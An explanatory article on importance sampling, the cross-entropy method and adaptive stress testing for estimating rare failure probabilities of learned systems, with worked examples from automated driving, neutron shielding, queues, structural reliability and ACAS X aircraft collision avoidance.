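# Importance sampling and cross-entropy methods for rare failures of learned systems

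## Estimating rare failures by sampling from a different distribution

Importance sampling estimates a property of one probability distribution using random samples from another. Safety testers mainly use it to estimate small failure probabilities. A system that fails once in a hundred thousand trials will usually pass every case in an ordinary test campaign, so the tester samples cases from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure to correct for its increased frequency. Researchers now apply the method to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as the software that steers an automated car.

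The quantity to estimate is the failure probability p, which is defined only relative to a nominal distribution, the distribution of inputs or scenarios in normal use. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested a deep-learning driving policy on a simulated highway in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). Their nominal distribution modeled the starting positions, speeds and driver behavior of the other vehicles in ordinary traffic. They computed the minimum time to collision in each simulated run, and p was the probability that this time fell below a chosen threshold. The same policy would have a different p in denser or more aggressive traffic.

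### The cost of counting failures

The simplest estimator, plain Monte Carlo, draws n scenarios from the nominal distribution, runs the system in each, and divides the number of failures by n. Each run contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent runs divides that variance by n, so the estimate has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

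e = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np), and therefore n ≈ 1/(p e²).

For p = 10⁻⁵ and a relative error of 10 percent, n is ten million runs, of which about 100 should fail. The same relative error requires about 100 failures for any small p, because precision depends on the number of failures seen, but rarer failures take more runs to collect. Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) give the corresponding figure for p = 10⁻⁹ as 10¹¹ runs, which would take more than three thousand years at one second per run on a single machine.

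The error has to be measured relative to p because the absolute error is nearly meaningless when p is this small. If p is 10⁻⁵, an estimate of zero is off by only a thousandth of a percentage point, and plain Monte Carlo with 10,000 runs will return zero about nine times in ten. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, therefore ask for an estimate that lies within a given fraction of p with high probability. This is stricter than asking for a relative error of 10 percent, which means only that the estimate's standard deviation is 10 percent of p. For p = 10⁻⁵, plain Monte Carlo needs some 38 million runs to land within 10 percent of p with 95 percent probability, if the errors follow a normal distribution. Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of that distribution,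 requires 200 million runs to guarantee the same result.

### Reweighting draws from another distribution

Write f(x) for the nominal density of a test case x, A for the failure region (the set of cases on which the system fails), and g(x) for the density of the proposal, the distribution from which the tester actually draws. Multiplying and dividing by g changes nothing:

p = Σ f(x) · 1(x ∈ A) = Σ g(x) · [f(x)/g(x)] · 1(x ∈ A).

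Here 1(x ∈ A) equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all cases (for continuous inputs it becomes an integral). The right-hand side is an average under g, so the tester can estimate p by drawing n cases from g, adding up the weights w(x) = f(x)/g(x) of those that fail, and dividing by n. The expected value of this estimate is exactly p as long as the proposal g can produce every failure that can occur under f. Plain Monte Carlo is the special case in which g equals f and every weight is 1.

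The condition is that the proposal's support, the set of cases it can produce, includes every failure the nominal distribution can produce (*Rare Event Simulation*, 2015). If some failures have zero density under g, the estimate will on average fall short of p by exactly their nominal probability.

A proposal that meets the condition can still need far more draws than one that does not. In lecture slides for CUSO, a network of universities in western Switzerland, Henry Lam poses the exercise of estimating the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10, and offers three proposals. A normal distribution centred on 20 and an exponential distribution with mean 1 both meet the condition, because they can produce any value above 10. A uniform distribution between −20 and 20 does not, because it never produces a value above 20. But values above 20 account for less than 10⁻⁶⁵ of the probability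 being estimated, and a quarter of the uniform draws exceed 10, compared with about one in 22,000 exponential draws. The exponential proposal needs several hundred times as many draws as the uniform one for the same precision, and the uniform proposal's bias is too small to detect.

A small discrete case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a driving policy meets four types of scenario and always fails in two of them.

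| Scenario type | Outcome | Nominal probability | Proposal probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | safe | 0.9890 | 0.10 | 9.89 |
| Hard braking ahead | safe | 0.0100 | 0.30 | 0.0333 |
| Close cut-in, dry road | failure | 0.0009 | 0.40 | 0.00225 |
| Close cut-in, wet road | failure | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.0005 |

The true failure probability is 0.0009 + 0.0001 = 0.001. Suppose ten draws from the proposal produce one case of ordinary traffic, three of hard braking, four dry cut-ins and two wet ones. The raw failure rate of 60 percent estimates how often the system fails under the proposal, not in normal use. The safe draws add zero whatever their weights, so the weighted sum is 4 × 0.00225 + 2 × 0.0005 = 0.01, and dividing by ten draws gives 0.001.

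That sample happened to match the proposal's proportions exactly. Five dry cut-ins and one wet one would have given 0.001175. The relative error of a single draw is 1.04. *Safe Start* (2026) notes that the number of draws needed grows with the square of this figure, so about 108 draws bring the relative error down to 10 percent. Counting failures under the nominal distribution would take 99,900 draws to reach the same precision.

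### The proposal that would give the exact answer

The best possible proposal reduces the variance of the estimate to zero. This requires every draw to contribute the same number, which must be p because the contributions average to p. Every draw must therefore be a failure with weight f(x)/g(x) = p, so g(x) must equal f(x)/p inside the failure region and zero outside it. This zero-variance proposal is the nominal distribution restricted to the failures. In the example, it draws dry cut-ins with probability 0.9 and wet ones with probability 0.1. The weights are 0.0009/0.9 and 0.0001/0.1, both equal to 0.001, so a single draw gives p exactly.

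The formula contains p, the unknown failure probability, so O'Kelly and colleagues call the scheme "de facto impossible." A tester could get the same draws without the formula by sampling from the nominal distribution and discarding the safe runs, but each failure would take 1/p runs on average, as in plain Monte Carlo. Even a tester who already had many such failures could not compute the estimate from them, because the weight of each one is p.

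The zero-variance proposal is still useful as a target, and a tester who aims at it needs a measure of the distance left. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Writing h(x) for the density of the zero-variance proposal, it is

D = Σ h(x) · ln[h(x)/g(x)],

the average, over failures as they occur in normal use, of the logarithm of the ratio between their density under h and their density under g. D is zero when g equals h, and infinite when g gives zero density to failures that have positive probability under h. Swapping h and g gives a different number, so the order matters. The cross-entropy method, a procedure that fits a proposal in stages, picks from a given family the member with the smallest D.

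Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that roughly exp(D) draws, where D is this divergence, are both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that the logarithm of h/g stays close to its average. For the nominal distribution, D equals ln(1/p), so exp(D) is 1/p, which agrees with the number of draws needed for counting. For the proposal in the table, D is 0.66 and exp(D) is about 2. The result gives an order of magnitude but is no guide to how many tests to run. Owen calculated that a companion theorem in the same paper, read as a guarantee of 95 percent confidence, requires 6.55 × 10¹² times exp(D) draws. Computing D also requires knowledge of the distribution the tester is trying to learn about, a circularity that Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge.

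### Unbiased estimates and estimates that are usually close

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value. Importance sampling is unbiased under the support condition, but a tester normally runs the experiment once, and a single estimate may still be far from the true value.

If two entries in the proposal for the same four scenario types change, so that dry cut-ins have probability 0.0001 and wet cut-ins 0.5999, the support condition still holds and 60 percent of draws are still failures. But a dry cut-in now has weight 0.0009/0.0001 = 9. A sample of 100 draws has a 99 percent chance of containing no dry cut-ins, and the estimate is then near 0.0001, a tenth of the true value. Nearly all the remaining samples contain one dry cut-in, which raises the estimate to about 0.09, ninety times the true value. The estimator is unbiased,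 since its average over all samples is 0.001, but a single estimate is almost never close to that. The problem can't be detected from a typical sample, because every failure in it has the same small weight and the usual formula gives a relative error of about 8 percent.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, as problems grow harder, the ratio of the estimate to p tends to 1 if and only if h/g, divided by the sample size n, tends to zero for failures as they would occur in normal use. Here h/g is a failure's weight divided by p. In the example, nine failures in ten are dry cut-ins. For them h/g is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 under the proposal in the table and 0.9/0.0001 = 9,000 under the altered one, so the altered proposal needs well over 9,000 draws. Plain Monte Carlo would have worked better, since its h/g is 1/p = 1,000. The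 share of draws that fail is a poor guide to whether the estimate will be close to p, because it is 60 percent under both the table's proposal and the altered one. Beh and colleagues show that a proposal must produce failures often enough for many to appear in the sample, but meeting this requirement does not guarantee a close estimate.

With too few draws, the estimate tends to be too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that when n is far below exp(D), and under the same condition as before, the estimate is very probably below p. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, found a milder skew when using weighting to estimate a classifier's average loss. They drew 10,000 data sets from a normal distribution somewhat narrower than the one of interest. With two observations per data set, about twice as many estimates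 fell below the average as above it, and the imbalance faded as the data sets grew. They reported that the skew reverses when the sampling distribution is wider than the target, so weighting does not always favor low estimates. In rare-failure estimation, though, an inadequate sample usually makes the system look safer than it is.

Conversely, an estimate can have a large relative error and still usually be close to p. Suppose the proposal had neglected the wet cut-ins instead, giving them probability 0.0001 and the dry ones 0.5999. A wet cut-in would then have weight 1, a thousand times p, and the relative error over 100 draws would be about 100 percent. Yet about 99 in 100 sets of 100 draws would contain no wet cut-in and give an estimate near 0.0009, only a tenth too low. Bai and colleagues use cases like this to argue that variance can be too strict a criterion when the neglected failures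 contribute little to p. They offer their alternative to complement the variance criterion, since a tester seldom knows beforehand how little the neglected failures contribute.

### What the user has to supply

The first requirement is a nominal distribution whose density the user can compute, at least for the part of the scenario that the proposal alters. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) models a run as a sequence of time steps in which random disturbances, such as sensor noise or a push on a pendulum, act on the system. The density of a complete run also depends on the simulator's physics, the sensor model and any randomness in the system's own decisions, but these factors are the same in f and g, so they cancel. The weight is then the product, over time steps, of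 each disturbance's nominal density divided by its proposal density. The tester can therefore treat the controller as a black box, even if it is a large neural network.

If the densities are known only up to a constant, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n cancels the constant. The proposal then has to cover safe cases as well as failures. Owen points out that the best proposal for this version puts half its draws outside the failure region, so the variance can no longer approach zero. For a rare failure, the bound in the slides implies a relative error of at least about 2 divided by the square root of n, so reaching 10 percent takes at least 400 draws.

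A density that can be computed may still be wrong. O'Kelly and colleagues write that p is meaningful only insofar as the nominal distribution "is estimable", and they fitted theirs to recordings of highway traffic. If the fitted model makes close cut-ins half as frequent as they really are, the weight on each sampled close cut-in is half what it should be, and drawing more samples will not correct the estimate.

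The user also needs a failure test, a rule that decides whether each run failed, which is simple for a collision. The method works with a yes-or-no result, but it works much better with a severity score, a number that measures how close the run came to failure. Reliability engineers call this score the limit-state function. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) defines failure of a component as a score of zero or below. Delecki and colleagues use the opposite sign, with failure above a threshold. In their pendulum example, the score depends on how far the pendulum leans from the vertical, and none of 200 runs under the nominal distribution failed. A yes-or-no test would have given 200 identical results and no hint of where to sample next, but the angles show which runs leaned furthest and which pushes preceded them.

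## Earlier uses in nuclear physics, queueing, structures and aviation

Physicists, statisticians and engineers used importance sampling for decades before anyone applied it to learned systems. In most of their problems, they already knew something that helped them choose a good proposal, such as a formula for the nominal density or the one way failure was likely to happen.

### Neutron shielding and the origin of the method

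Importance sampling comes from the design of radiation shields. A good shield stops almost every neutron, so a simulation that follows neutrons one at a time rarely records one getting through. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, lists John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam and Hans Bethe among the scientists who worked on this problem, and traces the method to two others, Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation and Gerald Goertzel. Kahn's report of 14 June 1949 contains the identity the method is based on. Goertzel's report, dated a week later, deals more with the physics.

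They first called the procedure quota sampling, a name statisticians already used for something else. In a paper for an IBM conference held that November, Kahn credited Goertzel with the new name, importance sampling, and explained it. The user samples each region in proportion to its importance times the probability of reaching it, and a region's importance is proportional to what it contributes to the answer. Sampling in exactly this proportion gives the zero-variance proposal. For a shield, the importance of a position can be the chance that a neutron there goes on to escape. In 1953 Kahn and Andrew Marshall, also of RAND, presented the technique to operations researchers.

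Kahn's 1949 report on importance sampling predates the 1978 paper by Teun Kloek and Herman van Dijk that reference works often credit with introducing the method to statistics. Their paper used it to compute Bayesian estimates in econometrics, not to estimate rare failures. The underlying idea may be older than 1949. Andral quotes a footnote by the mathematician J. H. Curtiss, who had learned from the statistician W. Edwards Deming that survey samplers had long used the method in various forms, sometimes calling it sampling "with probability in proportion to size." The exact order of events in 1949 is uncertain, because the reports exist in several versions and Andral could not find one RAND report that may be older than Kahn's.

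Suppose a simplified shield absorbs every neutron at its first collision and is 20 times as thick as the average distance a neutron travels before colliding. The distance travelled then follows an exponential distribution, and the probability of crossing is e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 49 billion neutrons for a relative error of 10 percent. If importance sampling instead draws distances from an exponential distribution with a mean 20 times as long, 37 percent of the neutrons cross, and about 2,700 draws give the same precision.

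The chance of escape from this shield is e⁻²⁰, so no simulation is needed. Real materials also scatter neutrons, and a neutron may change direction and energy many times before it escapes. But physicists had a probability law for each flight and each collision, so they could compute the weight of any path as a product of ratios. They also knew roughly where importance was high. In the simplified shield, for example, a neutron's chance of escape grows exponentially with its depth.

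### Sequential tests, queues and repairable machines

In 1976 the statistician David Siegmund used importance sampling to estimate the probability that a sequential test reaches the wrong conclusion. In such a test, the experimenter examines the data after each observation and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Siegmund proposed exponentially tilting the nominal distribution and proved that one tilt is the most efficient of its kind as errors become rarer.

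For a simple test, this amounts to simulating the data as if the wrong conclusion were true. Suppose a drug works in either 40 or 60 percent of patients. The experimenter decides on 60 percent once successes outnumber failures by 30, and on 40 percent once failures outnumber successes by 30. If the true figure is 40 percent, the probability of a wrong decision is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁶, and plain Monte Carlo needs 19 million simulated trials to estimate it with a relative error of 10 percent. If the simulation uses 60 percent instead, nearly every trial ends in the wrong decision. Each success multiplies the trial's weight by 0.4/0.6 and each failure multiplies it by 0.6/0.4. Every wrong decision comes when successes lead by exactly 30, so it always has weight (2/3)³⁰. An estimate from a single simulated trial therefore has a relative error of only 0.2 percent.

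The calculation works well because the quantity that stops the test also determines the weight. A trial that ends 30 successes ahead has weight (2/3)³⁰, whatever order the successes and failures came in. In other sequential tests, the evidence can overshoot the stopping boundary by varying amounts, so the weights differ, but the boundary still limits how large they can be.

The length of a queue changes in much the same way, rising by one at each arrival and falling by one at each departure. Philip Heidelberger's 1995 survey of rare-event simulation covered long waits and buffer overflows in queues, along with failures of highly dependable computer systems. It focused on proposals for which the number of runs needed grows slowly as the event becomes rarer. For a single queue with random arrivals and exponentially distributed service times, a good proposal swaps the arrival and service rates.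 If the arrival rate is two-thirds of the service rate, a queue that starts with one customer reaches 30 before it empties with probability 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. Plain Monte Carlo needs 38 million runs to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10 percent. With the rates swapped, a third of runs reach 30, all with the same weight, so 200 runs are enough.

This recipe works almost perfectly for a single queue but can fail when customers pass through two queues in a row. Paul Glasserman and Steven Kou showed in 1995 that exchanging the arrival rate with the rate of the slower server is inefficient for some combinations of rates. A run with a single queue ends when the server has no customers left, but with two queues the slower server can stand idle while customers wait at the other, and the weight grows for as long as this lasts.

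In simulations of repairable machines, researchers raised the probability that the next event is another breakdown instead of a repair. For example, a system might have two machines and fail only when both are broken. Each machine breaks down on average once in 1,000 hours, and a repair takes one hour on average. While one machine is under repair, the other breaks down first with probability 1/1,001. Raising that probability to one half gives each system failure a weight of about 0.002, and cuts the number of simulated repairs needed for a relative error of 10 percent from 100,000 to 100. Systems with unequal components need more care, because the most likely route to failure may involve a component that seldom breaks. Perwez Shahabuddin proved in 1994 that sharing the raised probability equally among the possible breakdowns keeps the relative error bounded as breakdowns become rarer. His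 proof requires a model that lists every component and its failure rate.

### Structural reliability

In the 1980s structural engineers wanted to estimate the probability that the load on a bridge or an offshore platform would exceed its strength. They modelled loads and material strengths as a modest number of random variables, which they converted to independent standard normal variables. A limit-state function separated safe combinations from failures. In these coordinates the density depends only on the distance from the origin and decreases with it, so the most likely failure is the one nearest the origin, called the design point. Engineers commonly centred the proposal distribution there.

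Alf Harbitz used the design point differently in 1986. If the nearest failure lies at distance 4, every point inside a sphere of that radius is safe and need not be sampled. If the boundary of the failure region is flat, the failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With two variables, only one nominal draw in 3,000 falls outside the sphere, and sampling only there cuts the number of draws needed for a relative error of 10 percent from 3.2 million to about 960. With ten variables, one nominal draw in ten falls outside, so the tester still needs about 310,000.

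The saving therefore depends on having few variables, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on finding the nearest failure. Engineers usually looked for it by following the slope of the limit-state function, which works well if the function is smooth and has a single low point. If the search settles on the wrong point and another failure region reaches inside the sphere, the proposal can't produce the failures inside the sphere, and the estimate is too low.

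### Adaptive proposals and aircraft collision risk

In all these fields, theory or a separate search supplied the proposal before the main simulation began. In the late 1990s Reuven Rubinstein developed procedures that use the simulation results to improve the proposal. The first, published in 1997, adjusted the proposal's parameters to reduce the variance of the estimate. Rubinstein then minimized the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of the variance, which led to the cross-entropy method. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, by Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, describes it as an adaptive form of importance sampling. Users no longer had to derive a good proposal for each problem, although they still had to choose a family of distributions that contained one.

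Aviation also adopted importance sampling. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a predicted collision, advises the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews the current system, TCAS, and its successor, ACAS X. Collisions are too rare for accident records to show much about how well a new version works. Passenger jets suffer about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, or one every eight or nine years at today's traffic of some 75 million hours a year. Test flights are too few to provide the missing evidence. The team developing the ACAS X version meant to replace TCAS flew 279 scripted encounters in its two main flight tests, and used them partly to check its simulations.

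The nominal distribution in those simulations is an encounter model, a probabilistic description of how two aircraft behave when they come close. The models built before ACAS X use two Bayesian networks fitted to encounters extracted from nine months of radar tracks, which covered much of the continental United States. These networks represent how each variable depends on others; for example, aircraft tend to fly faster at higher altitudes. The first network generates the starting positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and the second generates their movements step by step. Separate models cover aircraft in contact with air traffic control, whose paths depend on each other because controllers intervene, and aircraft flying by sight, whose paths the models treat as independent.

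Failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. Counting near collisions makes failures more frequent than counting only actual ones, and it lets the simulator treat each aircraft as a point. The usual safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the collision avoidance system divided by the probability without it. In earlier simulations, TCAS reduced collision risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carried it (a risk ratio of about 0.12), and by about 62 if both did and their pilots followed its advice (a risk ratio of about 0.016).

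Even near collisions are too rare to count in ordinary simulations. Researchers, including Mykel Kochenderfer, were therefore using importance sampling by 2010, but a suitable proposal was hard to choose by hand. In 2016 Kim and Kochenderfer applied the cross-entropy method to the problem. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) states that their proposals belong to the natural exponential family, which includes the normal and exponential distributions. A formula gives the best-fitting parameters for this family at each stage, so the tester does not need a numerical search. The survey also notes that if none of the sampled encounters ends in failure, the estimate is zero and the procedure may never reach a good proposal.

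Aviation researchers had an explicit density because they had built the encounter model themselves, and they could use the distance between the aircraft as a severity score. They could be less sure that the model described real flying accurately. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with the advice from TCAS. A simulation in which pilots always follow the advice gives that accident a probability of zero, whatever proposal distribution the tester uses. For new types of aircraft, there may be too little data to fit an encounter model, and Katz and colleagues write that developers then have to rely on expert knowledge.

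### What learned systems lack

A learned system can keep some of these advantages. ACAS X chooses its advice from a large table of numbers computed in advance by optimisation, and researchers have trained neural networks to replace the table and save memory. The version that gives vertical advice takes five inputs: the relative altitude, the vertical rates of the two aircraft, the previous advice, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. A tester can evaluate such a network with the same encounter model, density and severity score as before.

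The shape of the failure region is harder to predict for an optimised controller than for a queue or a structure. One more customer always brings a queue closer to overflow, and in most structural problems more load never makes the structure safer. Katz and colleagues show a simplified version of the ACAS X table, which can advise a climb, advise a descent or give no advice. The table gives no advice when the other aircraft poses no threat, but also when a collision is so close that neither manoeuvre would prevent it. In level flight, it also gives no advice if the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude and there is still time to see whether it will pass above or below. A slightly more dangerous encounter can therefore produce a very different response. Similarly, a driving policy might brake for a car that cuts in very close but miss one that cuts in a little further ahead, so a proposal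 that makes every cut-in closer would sample few of the failures.

A camera-based driving policy also takes images as input, and nobody has an explicit density for those. O'Kelly and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the density over the surrounding traffic. The policy may still fail in several unrelated ways, and a tester who treats it as a black box has no list of components like the one Shahabuddin's method requires.

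Some recent work tries to learn the failure region before sampling heavily from it. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, simulated a car braking behind another. They began with a set of starting conditions that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that could brake at only 3. They used a statistical classifier to choose most of the trial runs close to its current estimate of the boundary between safe and failing conditions, and picked the rest at random to avoid concentrating on one area. They then drew a single convex shape around the predicted failures and sampled heavily inside it. They note that scattered failures would require several such shapes, since one shape around all of them would include many safe conditions. The method doesn't require a known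 boundary, but it still needs an explicit density.

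## Choosing between searching for failures and estimating their probability

Dietrich and colleagues searched for failures first and then estimated their probability. Many testers stop after the search, which is enough for some purposes. A developer who wants to fix a braking fault needs an example of it but doesn't need to know how often it occurs.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* separates three tasks: finding any input that makes the system fail (falsification), finding the failing input with the highest nominal density (most-likely failure analysis), and estimating the failure probability p. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (MIT Press, scheduled for November 2026), also treats falsification and probability estimation as separate topics.

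Falsification usually works by minimising a severity score. For a near mid-air collision, the score at each moment can be the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 feet and the vertical distance minus 100 feet. The score for the run is the lowest value it reaches. If two aircraft are 400 feet apart horizontally and 350 feet apart vertically when the score is lowest, the run scores 250. An optimisation algorithm then alters the pilots' manoeuvres, keeps changes that lower the score, and stops when the score drops below zero. None of this requires a nominal distribution, so falsification is the only one of the three tasks that a tester can do without a model of normal use.

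In some settings, though, a search will nearly always find a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. No driving policy could avoid that crash, so finding it tells the developer very little. Their method looks for the most likely failure rather than just any failure.

### How adaptive stress testing works

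Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The actions are disturbances, which can be anything random in the environment, such as a gust of wind or another driver's steering. At each time step, the learning algorithm, called the solver, chooses a disturbance. The simulator applies it, lets the system under test respond, and returns the disturbance's nominal density and whether a failure has occurred.

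The solver earns the logarithm of that density at every step. At the end of the run it receives a fixed bonus B if the system has failed, or loses the miss distance d, a measure of how far the run was from failure. The total reward is therefore

G = Σ ln p(xₜ | sₜ) + B for a failure, and G = Σ ln p(xₜ | sₜ) − d otherwise,

where xₜ is the disturbance at time t and sₜ the state of the simulation. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so among runs that fail, the one with the highest reward is also the one with the highest nominal density.

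Suppose B is zero and the solver has tried three encounters between aircraft. In the first, the pilots fly normally, the logarithms add up to −20, and the aircraft miss by 3,000 feet, so the reward is −3,020. The other two end in near collisions, with rewards of −40 and −30. The solver picks the −30 run, which is the likelier of the two failures. If the tester has no miss distance and instead deducts a constant 5 for not failing, the first run's reward is −25, the highest of the three.

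A much larger constant would fix the ranking but not show the solver which safe runs came closest to failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that a solver rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never find a failure. They simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing the road. Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems where rewards give little guidance, found failures in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve, and it did so without using the distance between car and pedestrian.

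Lee and colleagues used a different solver, Monte Carlo tree search. Their collision avoidance software was a compiled program that did not expose its internal state, so the solver could not choose disturbances directly. Instead, it chose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step, and the same sequence of seeds always reproduced the same run. The solver stored these sequences as a tree. In each iteration, it followed branches that had earned high rewards or had seldom been tried, added a new branch, and finished the run with random seeds, which amounts to drawing the remaining disturbances from the nominal distribution. It then updated the average reward of every branch it had used. After a set number of iterations, it returned the best run it had found, whether or not that run ended in failure.

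That run need not be the most likely failure that exists. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a deep reinforcement learning solver found likelier failures than tree search did, and did so more efficiently.

### Near collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They drew 100 starting positions for two aircraft from an encounter model and ran a separate search from each. Each search ran for 2,000 iterations of up to 50 one-second steps. Both aircraft carried ACAS X, the sensors had no noise, and the pilots followed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres.

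The searches found near mid-air collisions from 18 of the 100 starting positions. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so a pilot who had been told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. Other cases required a pilot to fly hard against the advice at first, or to accelerate suddenly towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues considered such sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model implied, because the model left out the earlier traffic alerts that warn pilots of nearby aircraft.

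With three aircraft, searches from 25 of 100 starting positions found near collisions, and some of these exposed a design problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and occasionally each of the three receives conflicting messages from the other two. The system then told all three to fly at the same vertical rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and they and the TCAS team were working on it.

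The 18 percent figure is the share of searches that succeeded, not the risk of a collision. In a separate evaluation of a later prototype, on about six million encounters from the same model, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, about a thousandth as large. The share of searches that succeed also depends on how long they run. Tree search found more near collisions when Lee and colleagues gave it more computing time, while plain Monte Carlo found none at any computing time they tried.

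They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. For each of 2,700 starting positions, they kept the ten best runs. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these runs, from 10 starting positions, and TCAS alone failed in 39, from 22. The comparison favours ACAS X, as the separate probability estimates do, but it doesn't show by how much. TCAS has 1.4 times as many failures if one counts runs and 2.2 times if one counts starting positions. In those estimates, TCAS's failure probability was 1.2 times that of ACAS X on the largest set of encounters and 2.2 times on the smallest.

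### Why search results do not give a probability

In that case the search and the estimates agreed on which system was safer, but they can also disagree. Suppose controller A fails in one region of the scenario space, with probability 10⁻³, and controller B fails in ten regions, with a total probability of 10⁻⁷. Each region takes up a thousandth of the space, and a simple search spreads 2,000 runs evenly over the whole space.

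| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure regions | 1 | 10 |
| Failure probability in normal use | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Expected failures in 2,000 search runs | 2 | 20 |
| Expected failures in a million normal runs | 1,000 | 0.1 |

B looks worse on both the number and variety of failures, although A fails 10,000 times as often in normal use. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2016) object that worst-case testing of automated vehicles may not be the fairest way to compare designs, because it does not account for how probable the scenarios are. Here the tester does not need importance sampling to rank A and B correctly, because in 10,000 runs drawn from the nominal distribution, A would fail about ten times and B would almost certainly not fail.

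Adaptive stress testing would often rank A and B correctly, because it searches for likely failures. But the most likely failure may contribute very little to p. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard with probability 0.001 in each second of a 100-second run. A driving policy crashes if this happens in both of the first two seconds, or three times at any point. The most likely crash is the double braking at the start, with probability 10⁻⁶. Each sequence of three brakings has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹, but there are about 160,000 such sequences, and together they have probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The most likely failure therefore contributes less than 1 percent of p. If a second policy crashed on just one sequence, with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶, adaptive stress testing would rank it as worse, even though it would crash about 75 times less often.

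When disturbances are continuous, the value attached to a failure is a probability density, not a probability. Lee and colleagues report 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the encounter in which the aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay, and this value would change if they measured climb rates in metres instead of feet. It can help to rank failures under one model, but it isn't enough by itself to estimate how often they happen.

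A search that finds no failure doesn't put an upper limit on p either. If p were above 0.15 percent, 2,000 independent runs from the nominal distribution would include a failure at least 95 percent of the time, so 2,000 safe runs are good evidence that p is lower. This calculation doesn't work for 2,000 search runs, because the solver chose each one in light of the others and may have spent most of them refining a single near miss. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) describes falsification as adaptive testing that mostly relies on random guesses, so an unsuccessful search does not prove safety. Lee and colleagues found no near collision between two aircraft for 82 starting positions, and they could not tell whether none was possible or the solver had missed one.

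Testers sometimes measure how thoroughly a search has covered the space. One measure in the survey is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. Low dispersion means that no large gap remains, but the measure does not account for how likely each region is. A small gap in ordinary traffic may contain far more probability than a large gap among bizarre manoeuvres.

Search results contain failures that plain Monte Carlo lacks, but the tester usually cannot weight them to estimate the failure probability, because weighting requires a proposal density that the tester can compute. In the tree search, most runs repeat an opening that the solver selected because of earlier results, then draw the rest from the nominal distribution. Given those earlier results, such a run could have started in only one way, so every failure that starts differently has zero density and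 the support condition fails. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, about 320 of the 2,000 runs in each search start afresh and draw everything from the nominal distribution. Counting failures among those runs is valid but equivalent to plain Monte Carlo with 320 runs.

A solver that outputs a probability distribution over the next disturbance is easier to reuse. The tester can stop training it, draw new runs from it and compute their weights, provided that the solver can still produce every failure. Training tends to narrow the range of failures it produces. Delecki and colleagues point out that falsification methods often converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) makes the same objection for systems that can fail in several ways.

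### Using a search before an estimate

A search is usually the better choice for debugging. One failure refutes a claim that the system never fails, and a developer can replay it, change the software and run it again. A failure probability would not have revealed the coordination problem with three aircraft, for example. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) similarly criticizes the cross-entropy method for giving an estimate but little insight into the behaviour that causes the failures.

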